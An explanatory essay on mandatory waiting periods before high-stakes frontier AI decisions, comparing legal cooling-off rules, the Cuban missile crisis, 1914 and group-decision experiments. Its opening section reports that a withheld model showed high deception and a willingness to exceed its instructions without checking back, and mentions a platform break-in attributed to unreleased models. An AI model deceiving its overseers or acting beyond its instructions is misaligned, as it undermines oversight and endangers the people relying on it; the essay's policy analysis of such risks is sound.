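# Mandatory deliberation delays before high-stakes AI deployment decisions

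## What a deliberation delay is and which AI decisions it could cover

A deliberation delay is a required interval between proposing or making a decision and its taking full effect, intended to improve the decision. Governments impose such intervals on many private choices. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) lists rules that make people wait for a gun, an abortion, a sterilisation, a marriage, a divorce or an adoption, and laws that let consumers undo a large purchase. Some people now want similar rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a legal limit on how soon a company may start using a new model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the proposed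 wait is perhaps 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and had already described it as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science. On September 28, the company confirmed that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. They raised them before the launch. If OpenAI had launched first, customers would already have been using the model when the company received the same findings.

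A mandatory delay would guarantee some interval of that kind, regardless of the launch schedule. It is much less clear that this would improve decisions, and most of the evidence comes from fields where lawmakers have used delays for decades.

### Three legal forms

A waiting period forbids an act until a set time has passed. Some places, for example, make couples wait between applying for a marriage licence and holding the ceremony. A withdrawal right lets the act take effect and then gives the decision-maker some time to undo it, as when someone buys new windows from a door-to-door salesman and cancels three days later. "Cooling-off period" is the common legal name for both.

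A review deadline binds the reviewer, who must decide by that date but may decide sooner. A council with eight weeks to answer a planning application can approve it on the first day, so the deadline keeps the applicant from waiting indefinitely but doesn't guarantee the neighbours any time. It delays the building work only if the applicant must wait for the council's answer, and then only for as long as the council takes. Readers of a draft AI law that calls for "a 30-day review" therefore need to know whether the 30 days are a minimum or a maximum.

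Grossmann writes that waiting periods "decouple choice from action", and his experiment compares a wait before choosing with a chance to revise afterwards. A player chooses how many of 25 boxes to open. Each opened box pays $20, but one hidden box wipes out all the winnings if opened. In one version the player chooses at once, in another only after a day's wait, and in a third the player chooses at once but may revise the choice the next day, before any box opens. Members of a representative sample of the US public then acted as rule-makers and could cap the number of boxes a player could open.

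Extra time for the player made no difference to the cap that rule-makers set. The data were about twelve times more likely if time had no effect than if it had one. Some rule-makers could also impose the one-day wait themselves, and those who did set the same cap as the others. They expected people with more time to take a little less risk, but they added the wait to the cap and never replaced the cap with it. If legislators think the same way, they would add a waiting period for AI models to safety thresholds without loosening the thresholds. The study provides no evidence on whether waiting improves choices, because only four people actually played.

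The third version of the game also makes the withdrawal right look more useful than it is. No box opened until the second day, so revising a choice restored the starting position. A buyer can usually send the windows back, but some AI decisions can't be undone in a similar way.

### Four features of any delay

Every rule of this kind has a trigger, a length and an exit, and it may also require work during the delay. The trigger is the event that starts the clock, such as a signature, a filing or the end of a training run. A decision-maker who controls that event can let the clock run before anyone else is paying attention. The required work could include testing the product, notifying the people affected or writing a report.

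How a delay ends is the least visible feature in most summaries of a law, though it often matters most. A rule needs a default for when the delay expires without a decision. If the council stays silent for eight weeks, either the householder may build or the site stays empty, and that choice determines which side gains by stalling. A rule may also let someone shorten the wait with a waiver, for instance in an emergency, or turn the delay into a refusal with a veto. News reports can easily blur the difference between a delay and a refusal. Ray wrote that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, while Beaumont wrote that the company was delaying it.

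Anthropic's trial of a waiting period shows how these features fit together. According to the pledge quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable for 14 days. The quoted pledge doesn't specify what must be done in that time or who must approve the research afterward, so by default the research may begin on day 15. Amodei has said that the period may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The stated aim is to slow the pace at which models improve their successors, so the pledge is primarily a speed limit. It would also serve as a deliberation delay only if somebody used the time to reconsider.

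### Four ways a delay might help

A long history of use is weak evidence that a delay works. *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that these periods stayed in consumer law because the intellectuals who advised government agencies replaced the old rationale with one based on biases in human judgment, rather than because the periods were effective. Since the rationale for a delay can be replaced so easily, it should include a prediction that could turn out false.

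The most familiar rationale for a delay is that emotion subsides. Elster (2007) observes in *Explaining Social Behavior* that emotions tend to have a short half-life, so any obstacle to acting at once could be an effective remedy. He adds that people rarely impose such delays on themselves, which is an argument for making them compulsory. If this is how delays work, a delay should be equally effective whether or not anything is done during it, the first days should bring most of the benefit, and the people who change their minds should mostly be those who decided in haste. This rationale seems to fit AI releases poorly, because companies usually plan them well ahead and the investor pressure that The Straits Times describes will still be there after a fortnight. It would better fit a sudden response to a rival's launch.

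A delay might also help by allowing time for new information to arrive. If so, its value depends on the work done during it, and a longer delay should help only while tests keep turning up new facts. Decisions should also follow the findings. If tests returned bad results during many delays and no release ever changed, that would be evidence against this explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the prediction, though the public knows the findings only from OpenAI's description of them.

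Alternatively, a delay might give people who were left out of the decision a chance to object. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Those objections became public through a journalist, whereas a formal delay would give objectors a set time to object and someone to send their objections to. If this is how delays work, they should help where the people affected know a decision is pending and can reach the decider, and a secret delay should achieve nothing, however long it lasts. Objectors with new facts or a veto should change more decisions than those who can only complain.

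The last possibility is that the decider must restate the reasons, usually in writing, and finds them weaker than they had seemed. AI developers already have a format for this in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. If restating the reasons is what helps, writing the same document without a wait should work nearly as well, and some deciders would probably drop their plans before any reviewer replies. Restating could also backfire by leaving a team more confident but no better informed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

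A delay can reduce the number of purchases or releases without improving judgment, because the nuisance of waiting puts some people off whether or not their plan was sound. Grossmann points out that a waiting period applies equally to people who had already thought the matter through. A fall in numbers therefore shows that decisions got better only if the bad ones fell more than the good ones.

A delay can also improve preparations without changing the decision. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reported. The company still planned to train the model. Such repairs may well be more valuable than reconsidering the decision, but a rule written for this purpose would specify the repairs and base the length of the delay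 on how long they take.

### Where a gate could stand in the life of a model

A deployment gate is a point where a model must meet stated conditions before it moves to wider use. A delay instead requires a set time to pass, and one rule can impose both. Where to place the gate depends partly on what a developer can still undo at each stage.

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on a very large body of data, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Along the way, they save versions of the model, called checkpoints. Developers could be required to pause before either phase or at a checkpoint partway through. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

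Training is in principle the easiest stage to reverse, provided the model stays contained. The developer stops the run, returns to an earlier checkpoint and loses some money and time. But restoring a checkpoint does not reverse a break-in, and Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

The next stage a delay could cover is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model for more than testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage between research in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and deployment outside the company. A company can quickly cut off staff access to a model, but undoing what the model has already contributed is harder. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems doing a growing share of the company's AI development, so before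 anyone withdraws a flawed model, it may have written code or shaped experiments that go into its successor.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about public releases, and that some researchers think internal governance for these systems may be largely absent. Outsiders would know even less if companies stopped releasing their best models. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. A delay required only before public release would not cover those models. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

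Limited release gives access to chosen customers or testers, normally with the model still running on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor their use and revoke their access, though they keep whatever the model has produced for them. Public deployment, the release to customers or the general public, is technically just as reversible if the developer still hosts the model, because the developer can restore the previous version or switch the model off. In practice, reversal becomes more disruptive as more businesses rely on the model, and it doesn't undo harm already done. Regulators and researchers still expect developers to be ready to reverse a deployment. Ziosi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a developer reassesses the risk after each safeguard and, if the risk is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts deployment or recalls the model.

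Releasing a model's weights, the numerical settings it learns in training, ends that cycle. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall copies from other people's machines. A right to withdraw the model is therefore useless for those copies, and a delay can help only if it comes before release. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and with rollback and shutdown still available. A developer that publishes weights cannot roll back or shut down the copies it does not control.

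Theft can have the same result without a release decision, because the weights exist and can be stolen from the first checkpoint onward. Nolan reports that Anthropic wanted to use part of its six-week training delay to tighten security around the weights.

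## The Cuban missile crisis: what a week of private discussion changed

In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and a small group of advisers took five days to choose a response to the nuclear missiles the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba, although no rule made them wait. Kennedy secretly taped some of the meetings and officials took notes at others, so the discussions give an unusually close view of what extra time can do to a decision. A U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, analysts recognised the missiles on the 15th, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of the 16th. He settled on a naval blockade on the 20th and announced it on television on the 22nd.

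### From air strike to blockade

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in *A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) that most of the advisers at first felt an air strike on the missile sites could be the only course. The tape of the first evening's discussion, in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, supports his account. The president listed three options: destroy the missiles, destroy the aircraft in Cuba as well, or invade. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had already described a middle course of openly watching Cuba and blockading further offensive weapons. He admitted it had "some major defects", and the president left it off his list.

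The main objections to a strike also came up on the first day. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of the missiles and aircraft that "we'll never get it all". McNamara thought any direct attack would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world. Mark White (2007), a historian who has checked the memoir against the tapes and minutes, credits George Ball, the under secretary of state, with being the first to compare a surprise strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, also on the 16th. The group therefore had the blockade option and the case against bombing within a day, but most members took several more days to be persuaded.

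On 17 October the president kept to his campaign schedule, partly to hide the crisis, and about 15 officials met without him and debated the blockade in detail for the first time, as Naftali and Zelikow (2001) recount in *The Presidential Recordings*. Late that evening Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, still wanted to hit the missile sites without negotiating first, and Taylor and John McCone, the director of the CIA, agreed with him. Three others preferred a complete blockade with a declaration of war. Several officials then wrote short papers overnight. In one, the Soviet specialist Charles Bohlen argued for giving Moscow an ultimatum before any attack, and the paper apparently persuaded Rusk to abandon his earlier position.

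Some new information made officials more inclined to attack. By the morning of 18 October, analysts had found sites for a second type of missile with twice the range, able to reach almost all of the continental United States. McNamara telephoned McCone to say that prompt and decisive action now seemed necessary, and the Joint Chiefs unanimously supported a full invasion. If the deadline for a decision had been that morning, two days of waiting might have led to a larger attack than the one the president first considered.

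Robert Kennedy recalls that by that night a majority favoured a blockade, but the president's questions unsettled people again. Some who had come to the meeting favouring an air attack left favouring doing nothing. The Joint Chiefs barely changed their view. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, their agreed position for the next day combined a surprise attack on "comprehensive targets" with a complete blockade.

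On the 19th the civilian advisers worked in a more orderly way. They split into groups, and each wrote out its own recommendation, starting with the president's speech to the nation and working through what might go wrong afterwards. In the early afternoon the groups exchanged papers, criticised them and returned them for answers. This is close to the idea that a delay helps because people must restate their reasons. The exercise cannot explain the original shift towards a blockade, since a majority already leaned that way the night before. But it turned that preference into a plan, with a legal basis, a programme for winning over the Latin American governments and procedures for stopping ships.

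The president heard both plans on 20 October. McNamara warned that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best and that mobile launchers could fire the rest, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). The group never agreed. Taylor, the Joint Chiefs and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy still backed the strike, and two other senior officials supported it with minor variations. The president chose the blockade and told the military to be ready to bomb the missile sites within about three days. The blockade let him put off the decision to strike, which he could not have undone.

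The most precise estimate of what bombing could achieve came a day after that choice. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, presented his plan, and Taylor said that the military could destroy at best 90 per cent of the known missiles. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) add that officials assumed there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30. By those figures, a very successful first strike would have destroyed 27 missiles and left 21. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, recorded the same figure as a "90 per cent probability", which makes the strike sound far more reliable than it was. Robert Kennedy says that this meeting ended his brother's lingering doubt about the blockade, but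 it can't have caused the decision, which was made the day before.

Staff work during the week changed the planned strike. On 17 October planners estimated that hitting only the missile and nuclear storage sites would take 52 sorties (flights by single aircraft). Four days later, Sweeney's plan for the known missile sites needed about 350, including 100 to suppress air defences. Naftali and Zelikow attribute the growth first to newly found targets and then to planners adding escorts, attacks on air defences and post-strike reconnaissance. On the first evening the president had liked the idea of a narrow strike because it would be easier to defend politically. By the weekend it had become a large air attack, which generals and McNamara believed would inevitably lead to an invasion.

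### Would a faster decision have been an air strike?

The political scientist Graham Allison puts the case for delay most strongly. He writes in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012) that Robert Kennedy "had no doubt" the president would have chosen an air strike followed by an invasion if forced to choose in the first 48 hours after the discovery of the missiles. Robert Kennedy's memoir more cautiously says that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks", but does not name the alternative.

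The difference between 24 and 48 hours matters because opinion was moving so quickly. A 48-hour delay would have ended on 17 October if counted from when analysts identified the missiles, or on the 18th if counted from when the president was told. On the 17th, the group had only begun to examine a blockade. By the 18th, according to History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove*, the president and many of his advisers favoured one, although the Joint Chiefs had just hardened their position. The evidence that a decision would have led to a strike is therefore good for the first day and weak for the third.

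If the president had approved a strike on the evening of Tuesday the 16th, the attack would still have been days away. McNamara said that day that the earliest sensible date was Saturday the 20th, and Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography first, saying there was "no hurry in our book". The president would have had until the end of the week to change his mind. It is hard to guess whether he would have, because a government may find it harder to stop once it has started briefing hundreds of pilots.

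According to Allison, an invasion would have been far more dangerous than anyone in Washington realised, because the Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, designed for battlefield use, that the president did not know about. Allison believes that the commander would almost certainly have used them against an American landing and that the United States would have felt compelled to respond in kind. The advisers avoided this danger without knowing it existed. Their five days of discussion did not uncover the weapons, and another month of talking would not have done so either.

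Robert Kennedy's memoir is unreliable about his own part in the discussions. In it, he opposes a surprise attack from early on and leads the supporters of the blockade. White shows that on the tapes of 16 October he argued that an air strike was short-sighted because Moscow could send more missiles later, and that it would be better to invade and "take our losses". He also wondered about staging an incident as a pretext. White finds that he came round to the blockade only on the 18th, under Ball's influence, and that McNamara and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, did at least as much to argue for it. History News Network goes further and says that his hawkish views never really changed. It quotes him on the 19th saying that it would be better for later generations to face the Soviet threat and eliminate it now. White quotes him on the same day making a long moral argument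 against a sneak attack, and he may well have said both.

These corrections undermine the memoir's flattering portrait of its author more than its claim that the extra time helped. If White is right, Robert Kennedy, who later praised the extra days, wanted an invasion on the first of them and changed his mind more than he admitted. The claim that opinion moved during the week also doesn't depend on his word. White concludes that the president gave up an initial belief that an air strike was necessary, and the tape of the 16th suggests the same.

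The nearest thing to a comparison group was a set of senior members of Congress, whom the president briefed shortly before his broadcast on the 22nd. Many of them thought the blockade was far too weak, and Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright both urged stronger military action. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, the president remarked afterwards that their reaction, though more militant than his, was much like the advisers' own on the previous Tuesday. That would fit with a few days of argument having moved the advisers. The comparison is only suggestive, since the legislators had different jobs, had seen less evidence and would not have to give the order, and the president's remark is secondhand.

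The group first preferred force, but many of its members changed their minds within two or three days, and the president changed his mind too. Nobody can show that this prevented a nuclear war, because that depends on what Soviet officers would have done after an attack that never happened.

### The price of waiting

The missiles came closer to readiness while the advisers talked. On 16 October the CIA thought the whole complex could be operational within two weeks, though a single missile might be ready much sooner. By the 19th the agency reported that two of the three sites for the shorter-range missiles were already operational, according to *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987). The next day's briefing listed sixteen missiles as operational. Welch and Blight note that the advisers were somewhat confused about what "operational" meant, but nobody doubted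 that the missiles were getting closer to readiness. At the meeting on the 20th the president agreed that the threat was growing worse each day and said they might later wish they had acted sooner. Taylor said this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them.

McNamara said on the first evening that once the missiles had a nuclear capability, attacking would be so dangerous that the government would probably decide against it. By his reasoning, waiting could lead to a blockade simply because it made bombing more dangerous. This complicates the usual lesson, because the movement between the 16th and the 20th may have come partly from better thinking and partly from a strike becoming a worse choice each day. The records do not show how much each contributed, and the president kept a strike ready throughout.

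Washington could safely delay only because Moscow did not know that it had found the missiles. The president received the Soviet foreign minister during the week and did not mention them. The advisers expected the Soviets to hide the missiles or prepare them for firing if the news leaked, and by the 20th Bundy was reporting intense pressure from the press. Secrecy also kept Congress and the allies out of the discussion, so their objections cannot explain the change of course. The objections that mattered came from people already taking part, such as Ball and Thompson.

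### Five weeks in 1914

European leaders had much longer in the summer of 1914, and they ended up in a general war. In *The 1914 Case*, the political scientist Ole Holsti (1965) studied how they thought about time as the crisis grew. He predicted that as stress increased, decision-makers would give time more weight in their choices and focus more on the immediate future than the distant future. He also compared how they saw their own options with how they saw those of allies and enemies, and examined the flow of messages between them.

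Holsti used content analysis, in which coders read documents and count how often set themes appear. His sources were the published diplomatic papers of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia from 27 June to 4 August. He divided them into twelve periods with about the same volume of documents in each, so the periods near the end covered far fewer days. To test the prediction about time, he ranked the periods by how often the writers treated time as a factor in a decision, adjusted for volume. He then compared the periods before 29 July with those after. Holsti reports a reliability of 0.87 between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement. Governments sometimes stress urgency for effect, so he also checked the papers that officials wrote only for each other, and the findings were much the same.

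Holsti found that in the final week, leaders increasingly believed their enemies could and would land a sudden, crippling blow, though no state in 1914 had the weapons to do that. Leaders also came to see only one course open to themselves, which Holsti attributes partly to rigid mobilisation plans. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When the German emperor asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff replied that the army could advance only according to plan.

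Some officials acted to keep their rulers from changing their minds. The Russian foreign minister pushed a wavering tsar into ordering general mobilisation, then told the general in charge to issue the orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. In Vienna the chief of staff ordered mobilisation a day ahead of schedule, before the emperor could reconsider. A pause does little good if subordinates can make the decision irreversible before the pause ends.

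On the first evening of the 1962 crisis, McNamara explained that the president only had to decide whether he wanted the Air Force to be ready, and could decide whether to strike any time up to the day before. In 1914, by contrast, the preparations were themselves hostile acts and set off preparations by the other side. Holsti concludes that the ability to wait helps only if leaders think waiting will bring better results than acting at once, and are willing to believe that their opponents think so too. Kennedy's group could worry less about the second condition during its private week, because the Soviets did not yet know there was anything to respond to.

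The 1914 study also has a weakness, because a leader who writes more often about time may be losing perspective or may be accurately describing a situation in which every mobilisation left the other side with less time. Holsti also cites a contrary view from the sociologist Theodore Abel, who concluded in 1941 that governments choose war after careful calculation, well before the fighting starts. If Abel was right, a pause in the last week of July would have come too late to change much.

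### What stress does to judgment

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, Alexander George (1986) tried to explain why leaders might think badly in a crisis. In his account, a leader who sees an event as a severe threat to something he values feels anxiety or fear. How he copes with that feeling, perhaps by denial or by looking for more facts, affects how he handles information and what he finally chooses. The same event can therefore lead different people to very different decisions.

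Research generally finds that a little stress improves performance, but beyond some level more stress makes it worse. Past that point, according to George, attention and perception suffer, thinking becomes more rigid, and people take a shorter, narrower view. An official may then miss a warning, cling to a first interpretation or think only about the next few hours.

Time matters because people can recover from their first reactions. George notes that denial or blame may be only a temporary response that gives a person a chance to regroup before facing the problem. When President Truman heard that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and then settled down to deal with the problem. Robert Kennedy seems to have recovered in a similar way in 1962. According to White, he swore at the photographs of the missile sites and argued for invasion on the first day,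 but had stopped talking about invasion by the next. A sudden crisis that demands an immediate response may not leave time for this recovery.

But George says that stress does harm when it exceeds a certain magnitude and duration, and a delay adds to the duration. By the fourth day of the missile crisis, according to the memoir, strain and lack of sleep had worn people down and made them short-tempered. A waiting period that keeps the same exhausted people deliberating could impair their performance further. George leaves the effects of sleep loss to specialists.

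He also warns against applying the curve too broadly. Its shape varies from person to person, and for the same person it varies with the task, the occasion and the group. Quoting an earlier article he wrote with Holsti, he notes that few laboratory studies had used problems as complicated as those leaders face. Most of the subjects were students, younger and less experienced than cabinet members, and many experiments tested them alone, without the advisers and organisations that can support or constrain a leader.

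Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) had already tried to turn this literature into practical advice in *Crisis Management*, a review for the US defence research agency ARPA. They condensed more than 100 studies into 81 propositions about individuals and groups, and judged fifteen areas of knowledge solid enough to guide policy. One of these areas is the effect of time pressure. The more time pressure people perceive, the fewer alternatives they consider, and the more likely they are to decide before they have to and to choose wrongly. They advised officials to do everything possible to extend the time available before a decision.

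The missile crisis fits the point about alternatives. On the first evening, the president listed three options, all of them attacks of different sizes. A day later, his brother summarised five options, including an ultimatum and a blockade.

The standard of proof was lower than the word "substantiated" suggests, however. A proposition needed two or more methodologically valid studies, and it had to come from real decisions or seem "intuitively applicable" to them, so an experiment on students could count as evidence about cabinets if the reviewers found the comparison plausible. Shapiro and Gilbert also wrote that research had not settled the point at which stress turns from helpful to harmful, and anyone setting the length of a delay would need something like that number. One of their better-supported findings, that established groups handle crises better than improvised ones, fits poorly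 with 1962, when the president assembled his advisers for the crisis and did not formally establish the group until the day of his speech.

### The Bay of Pigs had more time

This evidence comes from a few famous emergencies. Historians and political scientists keep studying October 1962 and July 1914 because the first nearly ended in catastrophe and the second did. Cases chosen for their drama cannot show how often governments acted at once and did well, or waited and lost their chance.

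Kennedy's earlier approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion shows that time to deliberate can achieve little by itself. In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and his forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had been working on the operation for more than a year, and Kennedy's administration had almost three months to examine it. Robert Kennedy recalls "virtual unanimity" among senior officials, and anyone who disagreed did not speak out.

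The psychologist Irving Janis made the Bay of Pigs invasion his leading example of groupthink in his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. Doubters keep quiet, everyone takes the silence for consent, and nobody seriously tests the plan. More weeks of such discussion may only make the group surer of itself. Janis contrasted the invasion with the missile crisis, when many of the same people avoided groupthink.

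Robert Kennedy's account of the differences is similar. The president stayed away from some of the meetings in 1962 because strong men often recommend what they think a president wants to hear. The group had no chairman and ignored rank, and the president sought out specialists below cabinet level. After the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy had suggested that someone play devil's advocate whenever no one else objected, but he thought this was unnecessary in 1962. Janis wrote long before the White House tapes became public, though, so he depended on participants' own accounts, at least one of which flattered its author. The advisers in 1962 also had clear photographs to discuss and remembered the recent humiliation of the Bay of Pigs, either of which could have made them more careful whatever the procedure.

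The missile crisis decision turned out better than the 1961 decision on Cuba, though officials had far less time to make it. The procedure, the evidence and the president's experience had also changed in between, so the comparison doesn't show that deciding faster helps. It does suggest that the officials of 1961 would have gained little from another week of the same meetings. Researchers can isolate the effect of time only in experiments, where they can vary the deadline and keep everything else the same.

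## Experiments on groups working under time pressure

Psychologists often study group decisions with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. The task is useful for studying delay because the experimenter knows the right answer and can hurry only some of the groups.

### How a hidden profile works

Suppose three managers must hire either Ames or Boyd, and every fact about the candidates counts equally. Ames has six strengths and three weaknesses, while Boyd has three strengths and six weaknesses, so Ames is the better choice. The managers have different files. All three files list the shared facts, which are Ames's weaknesses and Boyd's strengths. Each file also lists four private facts that appear in no other file, two of them strengths of Ames and two of them weaknesses of Boyd. The numbers follow an example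 in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*.

| | One manager's file | All three files together |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Boyd | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Before they talk, all three managers prefer Boyd, so they would vote unanimously for the wrong person. In principle the mistake is easy to correct, because each manager is missing eight facts that all favour Ames. A manager who simply counts the facts for each person should switch after hearing three of these.

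Only one manager can mention a private fact, while all three can mention a shared one. Suppose each manager independently has a 30 per cent chance of bringing up any fact they know in a short meeting. The chance that somebody mentions a particular shared fact is then about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a private fact. If a longer meeting raises each manager's chance to 80 per cent, the figures become 99 and 80 per cent. Extra time should therefore increase the chance of a mention more for private facts than for shared ones, provided that people use it to bring up new facts instead of repeating old ones.

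Real groups do badly at these tasks. In the original experiment by Stasser and Titus (1985), 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had the same information, but only 18 per cent did when the profile was hidden. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) cites those figures and a later review that put the usual success rate between zero and 30 per cent. Lu, Yuan and McLeod found in a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Stasser and Titus concluded that discussion tends to reflect the bias in what people knew beforehand and does little to correct it.

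### Hurry helped some groups and hurt others

In 1999 the psychologists Janice Kelly and Steven Karau tested how time pressure affects group decisions, in an experiment described in Bowman (2002), *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution*. Groups of three chose which of two cholesterol drugs a company should market. Kelly and Karau told some groups to decide as quickly as possible and others to take as much time as they needed. They also varied which facts each member received, so that some groups initially leaned towards the better drug, some mildly preferred the worse one and some strongly preferred the worse one.

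Time pressure improved the choices of groups that already preferred the better drug and worsened those of groups with a mild preference for the worse drug. It seemed to slightly help groups with a strong preference for the worse drug, but Kelly and Karau had not predicted this, and the result only approached statistical significance.

The time pressure in this experiment was weak, and even the hurried groups reported feeling little of it. The hurried groups also had to imagine reporting their decision to the company's president, which may have made them more careful, and their instructions put more emphasis on finding the correct answer. Either difference could have produced the small advantage that seemed to come from hurrying.

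Karau's doctoral dissertation, *Group interaction and group decision-making*, used a similar drug task and found almost the reverse. Time pressure led to worse decisions only when members began with a strong consensus for the wrong drug. The results may differ because members could consult their fact sheets in the dissertation experiment but had to rely on memory in the 1999 one. Until someone confirms this explanation, the two results together give no clear rule about when time pressure is harmful.

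In 1992, Karau and Kelly proposed the attentional focus model to explain why time pressure sometimes helps groups and sometimes hurts them. In their account, people short of time concentrate on whatever seems most prominent and most central to finishing the task, and ignore the rest. This improves the result if the prominent features are the ones that matter, but harms it if the answer depends on something the group ignored. People with far more time than they need may drift into socialising, so the model predicts that groups do best under moderate pressure.

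The model seems to predict that time pressure will hurt the managers' decision. Boyd's strengths are in every file and come up first, so a rushed group will concentrate on them. But after the 1999 experiment, Bowman argued that a private fact stands out because it contradicts what everybody thinks, so time pressure would direct attention to it. He therefore predicted that time pressure would help groups with a strong wrong preference. Bowman later acknowledged that the model can explain either result, because it does not specify in advance which features people will find prominent. Karau and Kelly (2004), in *Time Pressure and Team Performance*, add that the effect may depend on the type of task, the structure of the group and the personalities in it. That is plausible, but it makes the model even harder to test.

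### Bowman's experiment with cash prizes

Bowman tried to reproduce the 1999 result with stronger time pressure and got the opposite. The experiment used 354 communication students at Michigan State University in 118 groups of three. Each student read about two cholesterol drugs, and 87 per cent at first preferred the worse one. Of 49 other students who read all the facts, 82 per cent preferred the better drug, so even groups that shared every fact would probably have chosen wrongly sometimes.

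A group could win a $60 prize by lottery only if it chose the better drug. In the hurried groups, only the fastest of the correct groups qualified for the draw, and the experimenter gave them a stopwatch. In the unhurried groups, every correct answer qualified, and the instructions said there was no need to rush. The hurried groups talked for an average of 218 seconds and the unhurried groups for 715.

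Bowman also had some groups of students hand back their fact sheets and talk from memory. Other groups kept their sheets, and a third set received sheets with each member's private facts underlined. The table gives the share of groups that chose the better drug.

| During the discussion, members had | Hurried groups | Unhurried groups |
|---|---|---|
| Only their memory | 18.8% (3 of 16) | 20.0% (3 of 15) |
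| Fact sheets | 23.3% (7 of 30) | 44.8% (13 of 29) |
| Fact sheets with private facts underlined | 42.9% (6 of 14) | 71.4% (10 of 14) |

Altogether, 26 of the 58 unhurried groups chose the right drug (45 per cent), compared with 16 of the 60 hurried groups (27 per cent), so most groups chose wrongly even with plenty of time. The difference is large enough to matter in practice, but it is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and no single row is significant alone. The result is somewhat more credible because it contradicted Bowman's own prediction.

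Extra time made no visible difference to groups working from memory. It seems to have helped only groups with fact sheets to consult, although the thesis could not establish statistically that the effect of time differed between the two conditions. Bowman and Gwen Wittenbaum published the experiment in 2012 as *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups*. The article does report that low time pressure helped particularly when groups had access to the information, and that groups relying on memory mostly discussed shared facts, while groups with fact sheets favoured private ones, especially when they were not in a hurry.

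Underlining the private facts also raised the number of correct choices. Among hurried groups with underlined sheets, 43 per cent chose correctly, compared with 45 per cent of unhurried groups with plain sheets, so underlining helped about as much as eight extra minutes of talk. That comparison is rough because only 14 hurried groups had underlined sheets. But Karau also found that groups with labelled private facts brought up more of them and made better decisions, so the evidence that labelling helps is more consistent than the evidence that extra time does.

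Bowman's experiment let the hurried groups keep talking and didn't make the unhurried groups stay, so it tested the effect of removing a reward for speed. A mandatory delay forces people to wait but may leave that reward in place. Executives racing a rival could decide in the first hour and spend the rest of a two-week delay on other work.

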